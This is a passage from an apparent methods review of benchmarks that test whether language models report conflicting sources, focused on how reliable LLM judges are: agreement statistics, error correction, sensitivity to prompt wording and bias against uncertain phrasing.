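But the measure seems the most likely cause. As with the response about drug X, splitting can turn a balanced sentence into two contested claims, so better hedging does not necessarily lower CS-C. NatConfQA's judge would give credit for the contrast between the two claims.

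ConflictScore could therefore miss the improvement that NatConfQA rewards. Scoring the same responses with both measures would show whether it does, and would take little work. Until someone does this, the small changes in CS-C are weak evidence that prompting fails.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving models more specific help on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. A general instruction to watch for conflicts in the retrieved documents raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.9 points across four models. Showing the model its own contested claim and the conflicting evidence, then asking it to answer again, raised accuracy by 1.0 to 4.1 points over the plain prompt. This comparison slightly favours the second method, because the model also got a second attempt. The feedback sometimes misled the models. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing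 it, then changed its answer because most of the retrieved pages contradicted it.

### Sorting web pages by answer

ConfRAG tests a related ability on longer texts. In *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,814 questions with about ten web pages each, averaging about 2,000 words a page. Answers to 57.2% of the questions contradict each other. The model receives five of the pages and must group them by the answer they give, then state each group's answer and the reasons for it. The paper appeared in July 2026, but the models it tests date from 2024 and 2025.

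| Model or group | Grouping | Answers covered | Reasons covered | Valid groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.370 | 0.452 | 0.151 | 64.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.373 | 0.368 | 0.133 | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.178 | 0.331 | 0.105 | 48.9% |
| People (150 questions) | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 | 100% |

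The grouping score is 1 when the model's groups match the reference exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. A grouping is valid only if every page appears in exactly one group, and an invalid one scores 0. If the averages include those zeros, GPT-4.1 scored about 0.61 on its valid groupings, compared with 0.69 for people. Formatting errors may therefore explain over half of the gap between GPT-4.1 and people, although Yuan and colleagues argue that formatting is not the main problem.

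The coverage scores are harder to trust, because a program assigns them by looking for keywords. People covered only 0.51 of the answers by this measure, which suggests that it rejects many correct paraphrases. It can also accept wrong answers. For the question of whether to avoid dairy when you have a cold, the keyword for one answer is "No". The program ignores capitals and searches inside words, so "Yes, milk is known to thicken mucus" would match because "known" contains "no".

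ConfRAG doesn't measure whether a model would report a disagreement without being prompted to. The prompt gives the number of groups to form, so a model that follows it can't make the most common error in NatConfQA, choosing one answer. This may be why models scored higher on contradictory questions than on the others (GPT-4.1's grouping scores were 0.51 and 0.40). Yuan and colleagues explain the difference by saying that opposed views are easier to separate than answers that differ only in emphasis.

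More answers made the task harder. GPT-4.1's answer coverage fell from 0.48 with two groups to 0.32 with four. This supports the suspicion that NatConfQA's mixed questions are difficult partly because they have more answers.

### Models released in 2026

There appear to be no published NatConfQA or ConfRAG scores for models released in 2026. Other tests of these models show that conflicting information still causes problems, but they measure different things.

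*DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents, which search through documents over many steps, on questions with one right answer. Adding one plausible document that stated a wrong answer lowered the accuracy of an agent running GPT-5.4 by 48 points. The agent should reject the false answer, so the result is only weak evidence of whether it would report a genuine dispute.

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) comes closer to NatConfQA's task, because the contradiction is in the supplied text. With about 1,000 words of text, models almost always gave one answer and didn't mention the other. But the prompt included the instruction "Answer with only the full name", which left models that followed it little chance to report the conflict. The researchers repeated only a limited set of runs without that instruction.

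In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models in August 2026 on 1,094 obscure facts about which sources disagree. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. The best model, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 50.4% and GPT-5.5 with 50.2%. These three gave only one account for most of the rest and got fewer than 3% completely wrong. Pan and colleagues supplied no documents, so a model could fail because it had never learned the second account. Putting both sources in the prompt would remove that cause of failure, and the scores might be much higher.

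## How far language-model judges agree with people

All the NatConfQA scores in the previous section depend on o4-mini's judgments. Nachshoni and colleagues compared those judgments with one person's grades for 120 randomly chosen responses from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two highest-scoring models, using both answering prompts.

The researchers compared the two sets of scores using Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation was 0.66 for answer recall, 0.62 for answer precision, 0.67 for conflict recall and 0.64 for conflict precision. The researchers call these correlations strong, but squaring them shows that one set of scores can account for only 39% to 45% of the variation in the other.

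The average scores differ more than the correlations suggest. The table shows percentages for the default prompt.

| Score | o3, by o4-mini | o3, by the person | Gemini 2.5 Pro, by o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro, by the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict recall | 67.8 | 46.7 | 61.8 | 46.7 |
| Answer recall | 71.1 | 84.8 | 67.7 | 83.4 |
| Answer precision | 93.8 | 85.5 | 96.2 | 79.9 |

The columns cover different samples. o4-mini graded all 269 conflicting questions, while the person graded about 30 responses per model and prompt, if the 120 were evenly divided. With 30 responses, a 95% confidence interval around 46.7% runs from about 30% to 64%, so chance could explain much of any single gap. But for both models, o4-mini gave higher scores than the person on conflict recall and answer precision, and lower scores on answer recall.

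Differences in the instructions probably explain part of this. The person had to look for words that signal contrast, such as "however" and "but", which o4-mini's prompt does not mention. A response that gave two incompatible figures side by side might therefore satisfy o4-mini but not the person. The person's broader instruction for splitting responses could also have changed the precision scores.

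The person's scores also support the earlier suspicion that o4-mini misses answers. Answer recall is higher than conflict recall in the person's scores, as expected, but it is often lower in o4-mini's.

The human check supported the main finding about prompting, that the conflict-aware prompt raises conflict recall. The human grader measured gains of 26.7 points for o3 and 33.3 for Gemini, compared with 16.6 and 17.9 under o4-mini's grading. The ranking of the two models is less certain because the graders disagreed. o4-mini scored o3 higher with both prompts, while the human grader scored the models equally with the default prompt and Gemini higher with the conflict-aware one. Nobody checked o4-mini's grades for the other six models.

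### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation in the 0.60s is compatible with a judge that is far too generous. Suppose a person and a judge each decide whether 100 responses report a conflict:

| | Person: reported | Person: not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: reported** | 47 | 21 | 68 |
| **Judge: not reported** | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| **Total** | 47 | 53 | 100 |

The totals match o3's two conflict recall scores, rounded, but the four counts inside the table are invented.

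*Raw agreement* is the share of responses on which the two verdicts match, here (47 + 32) ÷ 100, or 79%. Some of that would happen by luck. If the judge said "reported" 68% of the time and the person 47% of the time, with no connection between their verdicts, they would still agree on 0.68 × 0.47 + 0.32 × 0.53 = 49% of responses. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

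κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.79 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) = 0.59.

For yes-or-no verdicts, Pearson's correlation also follows from the counts:

(47 × 32 − 21 × 0) ÷ √(68 × 32 × 47 × 53) = 0.65.

That is close to the 0.67 reported for conflict recall, yet this judge overstates the rate by 21 points, and all its errors are in the same direction. Kappa and raw agreement don't show that direction. With graded scores, correlation doesn't show it either, since adding 20 points to every score the judge gives leaves the correlation unchanged. A table of counts would show what kind of error the judge makes, but Nachshoni and colleagues do not publish one.

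*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports enough to reconstruct a table comparing its judge's verdicts with people's, and the two agreed closely. The benchmark tests whether an assistant notices that something a user said earlier no longer holds. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, then asks for help planning the commute. People graded 240 responses from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge accepted 99 of the 107 responses that people considered correct and two of the 133 that they considered incorrect. Raw agreement was 95.8% and kappa was 0.92. Most of the judge's errors were rejections of correct responses, so the benchmark's scores are probably slightly too low.

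Seven of those eight rejections came from open-ended requests such as the commute plan, where a response can be acceptable without explicitly mentioning the change. The judge also had an easier task than o4-mini, because the judge's prompt gave the old fact, the new fact and an explanation of how one invalidated the other, so it didn't have to find the conflict itself.

Chao and colleagues' results also show why kappa is worth reporting alongside raw agreement. One group of 80 questions had the false premise that the old fact still held, and people judged only 14 responses correct. A judge that rejected every response would have agreed with people 82.5% of the time, but its kappa would have been 0. The actual judge agreed with people 97.5% of the time and had a kappa of 0.91.

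### A judge that overrated one model

Lenient grading by a judge does more damage when it favours one model. For WikiContradict, Hou and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 70B to grade responses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They compared its grades with people's on 48 responses from each of five models. The prompt for these responses told the models to consider contradictory information. The table gives the percentage graded correct.

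| Model (2024 test) | By people | By the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 | 39.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

The judge's scores were within about two points of the human scores for four of the models, but its score for Mistral 7B was nearly double the human one. This small model often gave both answers and then tried to reconcile them, and the judge accepted many of these responses as correct. Under WikiContradict's rules, such a response is incorrect if it merges the answers and only partially correct if it prefers one of them.

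The correlation between the two columns is still about 0.83. When Hou and colleagues ran the judge on all 253 questions, it ranked Mistral 7B first, at 50.6%, ahead of Llama 3 70B at 45.8%. On the smaller sample, people had given Llama 3 70B more than twice Mistral's score. Hou and colleagues warn that the judge probably overrated Mistral. They found no such inflation in the scores Llama 3 70B gave its own responses.

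The judge was weakest at recognising incorrect responses, the category that includes hidden contradictions. It found 55% of them, as did GPT-4, and GPT-4o found 60%. There were only about 20 such responses, so these rates are rough, but a judge that misses nearly half of them is a poor check on this failure. All three judges had an overall accuracy between 83% and 87%, mostly because partially correct responses were common and easy to recognise. Mixtral 8x7B, the fourth judge tested, matched people on only 26% of responses.

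These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may not make the same mistake. But models still invented reconciliations in the NatConfQA tests a year later, and the published correlations don't show whether o4-mini detected them.

People also sometimes disagree about these responses. Two of the researchers graded each WikiContradict response independently, and their kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.88 across the five answering prompts. It was 0.67 for the prompt that supplied two contradictory passages without mentioning the contradiction. We can hardly expect a judge to agree with either grader much better than the graders agree with each other. The researchers then dropped seven of the 55 questions because the contradiction was unclear, so the comparison with the judge leaves out some of the hardest cases.

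### Finding contradictions

To grade conflict precision, a judge has to find contradictions between passages rather than notice the word "however" in a response. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) tested this skill with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They built a system that compares each newly uploaded piece of text with similar stored pieces and asks the user to resolve any contradiction. To create contradictions, they used documents in which some answers had been replaced by other names or values of the same type.

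In 221 of the 617 pairs of text that reached the judge, the two texts contradicted each other. The judge flagged 174 of these pairs and wrongly flagged nine others, for a precision of 95.1% and a recall of 78.7%. The pairs it missed typically differed in only one name or number. In its explanations, the judge identified the difference but classed it as immaterial.

The high precision is partly due to the test material. In 333 of the 396 pairs without a contradiction, the two texts were near-copies, which are easy to recognise as consistent. The other 63 pairs came from different documents, and the judge wrongly flagged four of them. When claims were paired with evidence that neither supported nor refuted them, it flagged 30.7% as contradictions. False alarms also increased with longer texts, from 22 per 300 consistent pairs when the new text contained one claim to 56 when it contained six,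 although the judge found contradictions about as often.

Precision also depends on how common contradictions are. If they had made up 5% of these pairs instead of 36%, and the judge had kept the same error rates, its precision would have been about 65%. Most pairs of retrieved passages don't contradict each other, so the judge's precision in an ordinary search system may be closer to 65%.

Real contradictions were harder for the judge to find. It found 67.4% of 190 contradictions from WikiContradict, including 75.2% of the explicit ones and 53.6% of those that required reasoning. Zahweh and colleagues hoped to adjust the judge's strictness by having it state its confidence and ignoring conflicts below 0.40. This threshold never changed a verdict on two standard collections of sentence pairs, because the judge's stated confidence in a conflict was always at least 0.85.

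A judge can also find most contradictions because it reports them too readily. Hou and colleagues asked models directly whether pairs of WikiContradict passages contradicted each other. GPT-4 identified and reasonably explained about 88% of the contradictions. But when the researchers edited the passages to remove the contradiction, GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the pairs as consistent and made up conflicts for the rest. The corresponding figures for Llama 3 70B were 77% and 48%. Newer judges had far fewer false alarms on ConflictBench, though many of its consistent examples were easy.

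The choice of model can make a large difference. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models contradictory directions between imaginary places. The models could either infer where one place lay relative to another or point out that the directions were inconsistent. o4-mini pointed out the inconsistency in 99% of 380 trials, DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, and GPT-4o in 15%.

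This is encouraging for NatConfQA, which uses o4-mini as its judge. But Lin and colleagues reported no matching test with consistent directions, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. The trials may also have been very similar. Twenty places form exactly 380 ordered pairs, which suggests the researchers may have asked about every pair in a single set. Judging medical abstracts also requires deciding whether two studies measured the same thing, whereas tracking directions on a map is mostly arithmetic.

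### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can estimate what people would have found. Two rates are needed. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of true cases that the judge accepts, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of false cases that it rejects. Suppose a fraction *t* of responses truly report the conflict. The judge accepts Se × *t* of all responses correctly and (1 − Sp) × (1 − *t*) by mistake, so the observed rate *o* is

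*o* = Se × *t* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *t*) = (1 − Sp) + *t* × (Se + Sp − 1).

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*o* + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the invented table above, the judge accepts all 47 true cases and rejects 32 of the 53 false ones, so Se is 1 and Sp is 0.604. The formula corrects the observed rate of 0.68 to (0.68 − 0.396) ÷ 0.604, or 0.47, which matches the person's rate.

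Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, measured o3's sensitivity and specificity as a judge. They inserted contradictions into scientific papers and had o3 decide whether AI-written reviews had spotted them. For sensitivity, they identified by hand 50 reviews that had definitely spotted the error, and o3 accepted 86.8% of them on average over ten runs. For specificity, they used reviews of unaltered papers, which had no inserted error to spot, and o3 correctly answered "no" 99.9% of the time.

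With these rates, an observed detection rate of 50% becomes (0.5 − 0.001) ÷ (0.868 + 0.999 − 1), or about 57.6%. The true rate is higher because the judge misses some good reviews but almost never accepts one wrongly. Teo and colleagues do not apply this correction, but they note that their scores may be too low for this reason.

The corrected rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 67%, because sensitivity was measured on 50 reviews and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75% to 94%. Running the judge ten times on the same reviews doesn't remove this uncertainty. The specificity estimate may also be too high. It fell to 97.4% when the researchers replaced the reviews with outlines, which mention more of each paper's content, and that would lower the corrected rate to 56.3%.

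The correction becomes unreliable when a judge is barely better than guessing, because Se + Sp − 1 is then close to 0 and small errors in the rates cause large errors in the result. GPT-4's sensitivity (Se) of 88% and specificity (Sp) of 44% for finding contradictions in WikiContradict give a denominator of only 0.32. If that judge reported contradictions in half of a new set of passages, the formula would give a true rate of about −19%. This impossible result means that the judge's error rates on the new passages differ from those on the old ones.

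A judge's error rates can also vary between the models it grades. If the judge is better than guessing, applying the same two error rates to every model can't change their ranking, because a higher observed rate always gives a higher corrected rate. This correction would have wrongly left Mistral 7B in first place on WikiContradict. Fixing that mistake requires estimating the judge's error rates separately for Mistral's responses, using a sample graded by people.

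A simpler adjustment is to shift the judge's scores by their average difference from human scores. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) did this in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, using 200 responses graded by people. After the adjustment, their system's share of conflicts handled correctly fell from 52.5% to 51.2%, and its rate of unsupported or contradicted claims rose from 33.1% to 34.8%.

But a fixed shift is only right for responses with the same mixture of true and false cases as the audited ones. Hossain and colleagues deliberately balanced their sample between correct and incorrect responses and across systems, so the shift on the full benchmark could be different. They also report kappas of 0.79 to 0.85 between the two human annotators, which show that people could apply the grading rules fairly consistently but don't measure how well the judge did.

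### Could a judge replace an annotator?

None of these statistics settles how much agreement is enough. A kappa of 0.6 might be poor if people agree with one another almost perfectly, but quite good if their own kappa is 0.67. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual members of a group of annotators. The test requires at least three people who have labelled the same sample, and works as follows:

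1. Leave out one annotator, say Ann.
2. For each response, compare Ann's label with the other annotators' labels, then do the same for the judge's label. Whichever matches them better wins that response, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the share of responses that Ann and the judge each win. The judge beats Ann if its share is greater than hers minus an allowance, ε, and a significance test shows that this is unlikely to be luck.
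4. Repeat the comparison for every other annotator. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance is there because researchers may accept slightly worse labels from a judge that is cheaper and faster than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest setting it to 0.2 when the annotators are experts, whose time is expensive, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.

Suppose a language-model judge and a human annotator, Ann, are compared on 50 responses. They tie on 40, the judge does better on four, and Ann does better on six. Counting ties as wins for both, the judge's share of wins is 44/50, or 0.88, and Ann's is 46/50, or 0.92. If the test allows the judge to trail by up to 0.2, the judge comfortably counts as beating Ann. With an allowance of 0.1 it does not, because the sample is too small to rule out a true gap of more than 0.1. Since the allowance can change the verdict,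 researchers should choose it before they see the results.

The published checks on NatConfQA and WikiContradict used too few annotators for this test, with one for NatConfQA and two per response for WikiContradict. Having two more people annotate NatConfQA's 120 responses would take fairly little work, and would also show how much people disagree about whether a response reports a conflict.

A judge could pass the test overall by doing well on most models' responses while still overrating one model's, as the WikiContradict judge overrated Mistral 7B's. Those responses made up only a fifth of the sample, and the judge's totals for the other four models were close to people's. Researchers who want to rank models should therefore run the test separately on each model's responses.

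## What happens when the judge's prompt changes

Nachshoni and colleagues graded every response with the same judge prompts, including the one about whether two answers are "clearly indicated" as conflicting. Another team could easily word that prompt differently, and the scores might change.

A judge prompt can change in its wording, its criterion or its output format. If the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, the verdicts should stay the same. If the criterion changes what counts as reporting a conflict, some verdicts should change. If the format changes, for example from true or false to a score from 1 to 5, someone has to decide which scores count as "true".

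The table applies each change to a shortened version of NatConfQA's question. The rewritten questions are illustrations and don't come from the dataset. The response under test is "One source puts the warming at 0.45 °C. Another puts it at 0.8 °C."

| Version | Question for the judge | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Does the response clearly indicate that the two answers conflict? | Debatable, because no word marks the contrast |
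| Rewording | Does the response make it clear that the two answers contradict each other? | The same as for the original |
| New criterion | Does the response mention both answers? | True |
| New format | From 1 to 5, how clearly does the response present the two answers as conflicting? | Perhaps 3, which is "true" only if the cut-off is 3 or lower |

It can be hard to tell a rewording from a new criterion. Deleting "clearly" from the original question, for example, might lead a judge to accept a response that only hints at a conflict. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of nine recent models by researchers at Meta, avoids paraphrases because a small change of wording can alter how a judge interprets a specific policy.

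### Measuring the effect of rewording

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran the largest of these rewording tests in *JudgeSense*. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks, each with two wordings of the same instruction. One fact-checking instruction, for example, is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another is "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

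A judge can also change its verdict when it gets the same prompt twice. The researchers therefore repeated each prompt and subtracted the judge's agreement across repeats from its agreement across the two wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5's coherence rating, for example, stayed the same for 99.8% of summaries when the prompt was repeated and for 79.2% when the wording changed, a drop of 20.6 points. The table shows the average drop for all judges with reliable data.

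| Task | Verdict | Agreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent is a summary? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Is a statement true? | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Which response is better? | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A or B | 3.4 points |

The researchers treated a loss of more than two points as large enough to matter in practice, a threshold they set after seeing some results. Because models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, the researchers also grouped the judges by developer when calculating the uncertainty. With this grouping, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above the threshold.

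Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point format. When Bellibatlu and colleagues converted the ratings to "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most changes on the full scale were by a single point. This doesn't show that yes-or-no judges are more reliable, because a judge's confidence in a "yes" can fall without changing the answer. On a five-point scale, the same shift might turn a 5 into a 4 and count as a disagreement.

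Measuring the effect of a prompt change as a drop from a judge's agreement with itself on repeated prompts can understate the effect for inconsistent judges, which have less agreement to lose. DeepSeek V4 Flash's agreement on coherence fell by only 5.4 points, but from a baseline of just 67%. The averages therefore include only cases with at least 90% agreement on repeated prompts.

NatConfQA's conflict question is closest in format to the question about factual accuracy, so rewording it might change around 6% of o4-mini's verdicts. This is a rough guess, because the 25 judges include no OpenAI models and deciding whether a response "clearly" reports a conflict could be more sensitive to wording than deciding whether a statement is true. The estimates also assume that the paired instructions mean the same thing, which no independent person checked. In an earlier version of the benchmark,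 since withdrawn, one instruction mistakenly reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so a judge that answered both versions correctly appeared to contradict itself.

Judges still change some verdicts when the wording stays the same. The judges in *Jagged Judges*, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on average when the researchers repeated a prompt, added a string of random characters or swapped the order of two arguments. Judges were likely to be unsure about most of the test items, so these rates may be higher than usual.

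### Two smaller tests

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, choose the better of two responses to each of ten questions. Each judge compared every pair 20 times with each of two prompts. In five of the 20 combinations of judge and question, the response chosen most often differed between the two prompts.

That 25% estimate is very uncertain. Even if the 20 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 47%. Some of the changes may also be due to chance. In a separate experiment with 50 trials per question, the majority of 20 trials matched the majority of all 50 about 97% of the time, which suggests that one or two of the five changes could have happened without a new prompt. The pairs were also deliberately chosen to be close in quality, which makes changes more likely.

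Yagubyan describes the two prompts as equivalent in meaning, but the second adds step-by-step instructions, so it may have changed how the judges reached a decision as well as how they read the question.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tested a prompt change that went beyond wording. Ten models rated summaries from 1 to 5, first with the list of valid scores in the prompt and then without it. About 30% of the scores moved by one point, yet the researchers call their system "highly robust" to changes in the prompt.

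Their claim is more reasonable for the system than for a single judge. The system selects a panel of judges for each summary and combines their scores. With the new prompt, an average of 3.5 of the four panel members stayed the same, and the combined scores hardly changed. But the researchers had used scores from the new prompt to retrain the models that select the panel, so the system had a chance to adapt.

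They also point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the human score was unchanged for 439 of 495 summaries. Agreement here means an exact match, so if a person gave a summary 5 and Gemini's score moved from 2 to 3, the agreement would count as unchanged. The one-point shifts would matter more if someone used the scores to pass or fail individual responses.

### Changed verdicts and changed rankings

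None of these studies tested whether a new prompt changes the ranking of the models being graded. Suppose a rewording changed 5.7% of the verdicts on NatConfQA's 269 conflicting questions, or about 15 for each model. If half of them changed from true to false and half from false to true, the model's score would barely move. As with other judge errors, the ranking changes only if the rewording affects models differently. In the worst case, one model would gain 15 true verdicts and another would lose 15, changing the gap between them by about 11 points. GPT-4o, with a conflict recall of 37.8%, would still rank behind o3, with 67.8%. But only about two questions separate DeepSeek-V3 (55.5%) from Gemini 2.0 Flash (54.7%), so their order could easily depend on the wording.

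Yagubyan makes a similar calculation for repeated runs of the same prompt. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's usual choice, so a benchmark of 100 questions would have about 14 such verdicts in a single run. Yagubyan warns that this could reverse the ranking of models whose scores are within ten points of each other. The risk is probably smaller than this count suggests, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

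### A judge can be stable and still be wrong

Giving the same verdicts when the prompt is reworded is not enough for *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. A judge that answered "true" to every question would pass any test of rewording, but its verdicts would give no information about the responses.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a test with two parts. They keep the judge's instructions the same and edit the text it grades. If *J*(*x*) is the judge's verdict on text *x* and *T*(*x*) is the edited text, they measure:

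- **Invariance, *S***: the probability that *J*(*T*(*x*)) = *J*(*x*) when the edit should not affect the verdict.
- **Sensitivity, *R***: the probability that *J*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *J*(*x*) when the edit changes what the correct verdict is.

A good judge scores high on both *S* and *R*. A judge that always answers "true" has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an *S* of 0 and an *R* of 1. Averaging the two numbers would give both useless judges a score of 0.5, so the researchers report them separately.

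One experiment tested whether judges notice overclaiming in scientific statements. Suppose a study supports the sentence "The method may improve performance in this basin." Changing "this basin" to "all basins" makes the claim too broad, and deleting "may" makes it too certain. Other edits were harmless and changed only details such as formatting, clause order or formality.

A language model wrote the edits, a model from a different family checked them, and three people labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect. They also dropped two kinds of supposedly harmless edit, both of which made sentences longer, because the annotators disagreed too often about whether these edits changed the claim. This left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should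 not.

Seven judges from other model families graded the sentences on a scale. The researchers converted each judge's grades to verdicts, using a separate cut-off for each judge that kept *S* at 0.90 or higher. On average, the judges ignored about 95% of the harmless edits (*S* = 0.945) but caught about 32% of the edits that mattered (*R* = 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an *R* of 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 0.093.

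The judges detected broader claims more often than more certain ones (38.3% against 26.2%). They did worst on deleted hedges, detecting only 21%. This is worrying for conflict judges, because the difference between reporting a dispute and hiding it can also be a word or two.

But the result may not apply to NatConfQA's judge. Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and o4-mini was not among them. An edit may also have affected a judge's assessment without moving its grade across the cut-off. The task was different too, since NatConfQA's judge receives two specific answers and has to decide only how the response relates them.

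### A proposed test for conflict judges

The same method could test whether a judge recognises reported conflicts. This proposed test, which has no results yet, starts from the response "One source puts the warming at 0.45 °C; another, however, puts it at 0.8 °C." The correct verdict is that the response reports a conflict.

| Edit | Edited response | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the figures | One source puts the warming at 0.8 °C; another, however, puts it at 0.45 °C. | No |
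| Replace "however" | One source puts the warming at 0.45 °C; another, by contrast, puts it at 0.8 °C. | No |
| Delete "however" | One source puts the warming at 0.45 °C; another puts it at 0.8 °C. | Depends on the criterion |
| Merge the figures | The warming was between 0.45 °C and 0.8 °C. | Yes |
| Invent a reconciliation | The warming was 0.45 °C until 1945 and 0.8 °C after that. | Yes |

Deleting "however" is the most informative edit for testing the criterion. NatConfQA's human grader looked for such words and might reject the edited response, while someone else could reasonably accept it. Several annotators should label these edits first. If they can't agree, the criterion needs a better definition before anyone can say whether the judge is right.

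The invented reconciliation is probably the most important edit to test, because real responses contain this error. A judge with a low *R* on this edit would give credit to responses that hide a dispute.

The test also needs responses without a conflict, to catch judges that rely on certain words. For example, "Dogs can test positive. However, cats and ferrets can too" reports no conflict, so the verdict should be "false" with or without the word "however".

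Researchers should calculate *R* only for responses that the judge classified correctly before the edit. Otherwise a judge that returned "false" for the original and "true" for the reconciliation would get credit for changing its verdict, although both verdicts were wrong.

The starting material could come from the existing human grades. The grader found that roughly 74 of the 120 responses reported their conflict, assuming the responses were evenly divided between models and prompts. Editing 100 responses in one way would give a fairly rough estimate of *R*. If the observed value were 0.32, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.42, which is precise enough to tell a judge that misses most reconciliations from one that catches most of them.

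### Do judges penalise uncertainty?

A response that reports a conflict often sounds less certain than one that picks a side. If judges mark down uncertain language, they could penalise responses for reporting conflicts, which NatConfQA is meant to reward.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this on 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing that people had already marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to each answer without changing its content, then gave the judges the question, the reference answer and the edited answer.

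GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form but only 73.7% when they sounded uncertain. Its acceptance of New Bing's correct answers fell from 88.9% to 82.3%. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller judge, accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form but only 47.8% when they sounded uncertain. GPT-4 Turbo instead accepted slightly more of GPT-4's answers when they sounded uncertain.

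Human graders were almost unaffected. Their accuracy on a sample of 100 answers was 87.3% for the plain versions and 87.0% for the uncertain ones. Changing the judges' prompts reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Uncertain language can also reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's responses only, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

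A later study, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), provides weaker evidence of the same bias. Llama models graded answers to job-interview questions and gave low scores to those with tentative phrases such as "I try to". For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 1 to a candidate who said they try to take feedback constructively. The researchers suspect that the model treated the phrase as a sign of low confidence, but its stated reason was a lack of detail, which is a fair criticism of a one-sentence answer.

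These phrases differ from a reported conflict. "I'm not sure, but the warming was 0.45 °C" expresses the writer's doubt, while "Sources disagree on whether the warming was 0.45 °C or 0.8 °C" is a definite statement about the evidence. A judge might penalise the first and accept the second. The judges with the largest drops are also old, so newer ones may behave differently.

NatConfQA is somewhat reassuring, because answer recall rose for most models with the conflict-aware answering prompt. If o4-mini did penalise this language when looking for answers, the effect was too small to cancel the improvement. The risk would be greater with a holistic judge, which has no separate score for reporting a conflict.

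### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to grade the same responses with several rewordings of the judge's prompt and report each model's lowest and highest scores. If two models change order between prompts, the benchmark can't rank them reliably. Repeating one prompt unchanged would show how much of the spread is random variation. The cost should be manageable, since Nachshoni and colleagues spent about $500 on all their experiments, including generating the responses, which could be reused.

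Averaging scores across prompts works only when the prompts use the same criterion. Averaging scores from "clearly indicates a conflict" and "mentions both answers" would give a number that measures neither. Several prompts can also lead to the same mistake. With Zhang's additional prompts, for example, candidate-side judges still did worse than holistic ones on ASQA, which suggests that rewording does not fix a procedure that overlooks missing answers.

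Publishing a fixed prompt before the test would stop researchers from choosing the wording that favours their own model and make scores from different studies easier to compare. But any flaw in that prompt would affect every study that used it. Researchers should also publish the judge's version and settings. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent it 50 items at a time, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, even though the instructions were the same.

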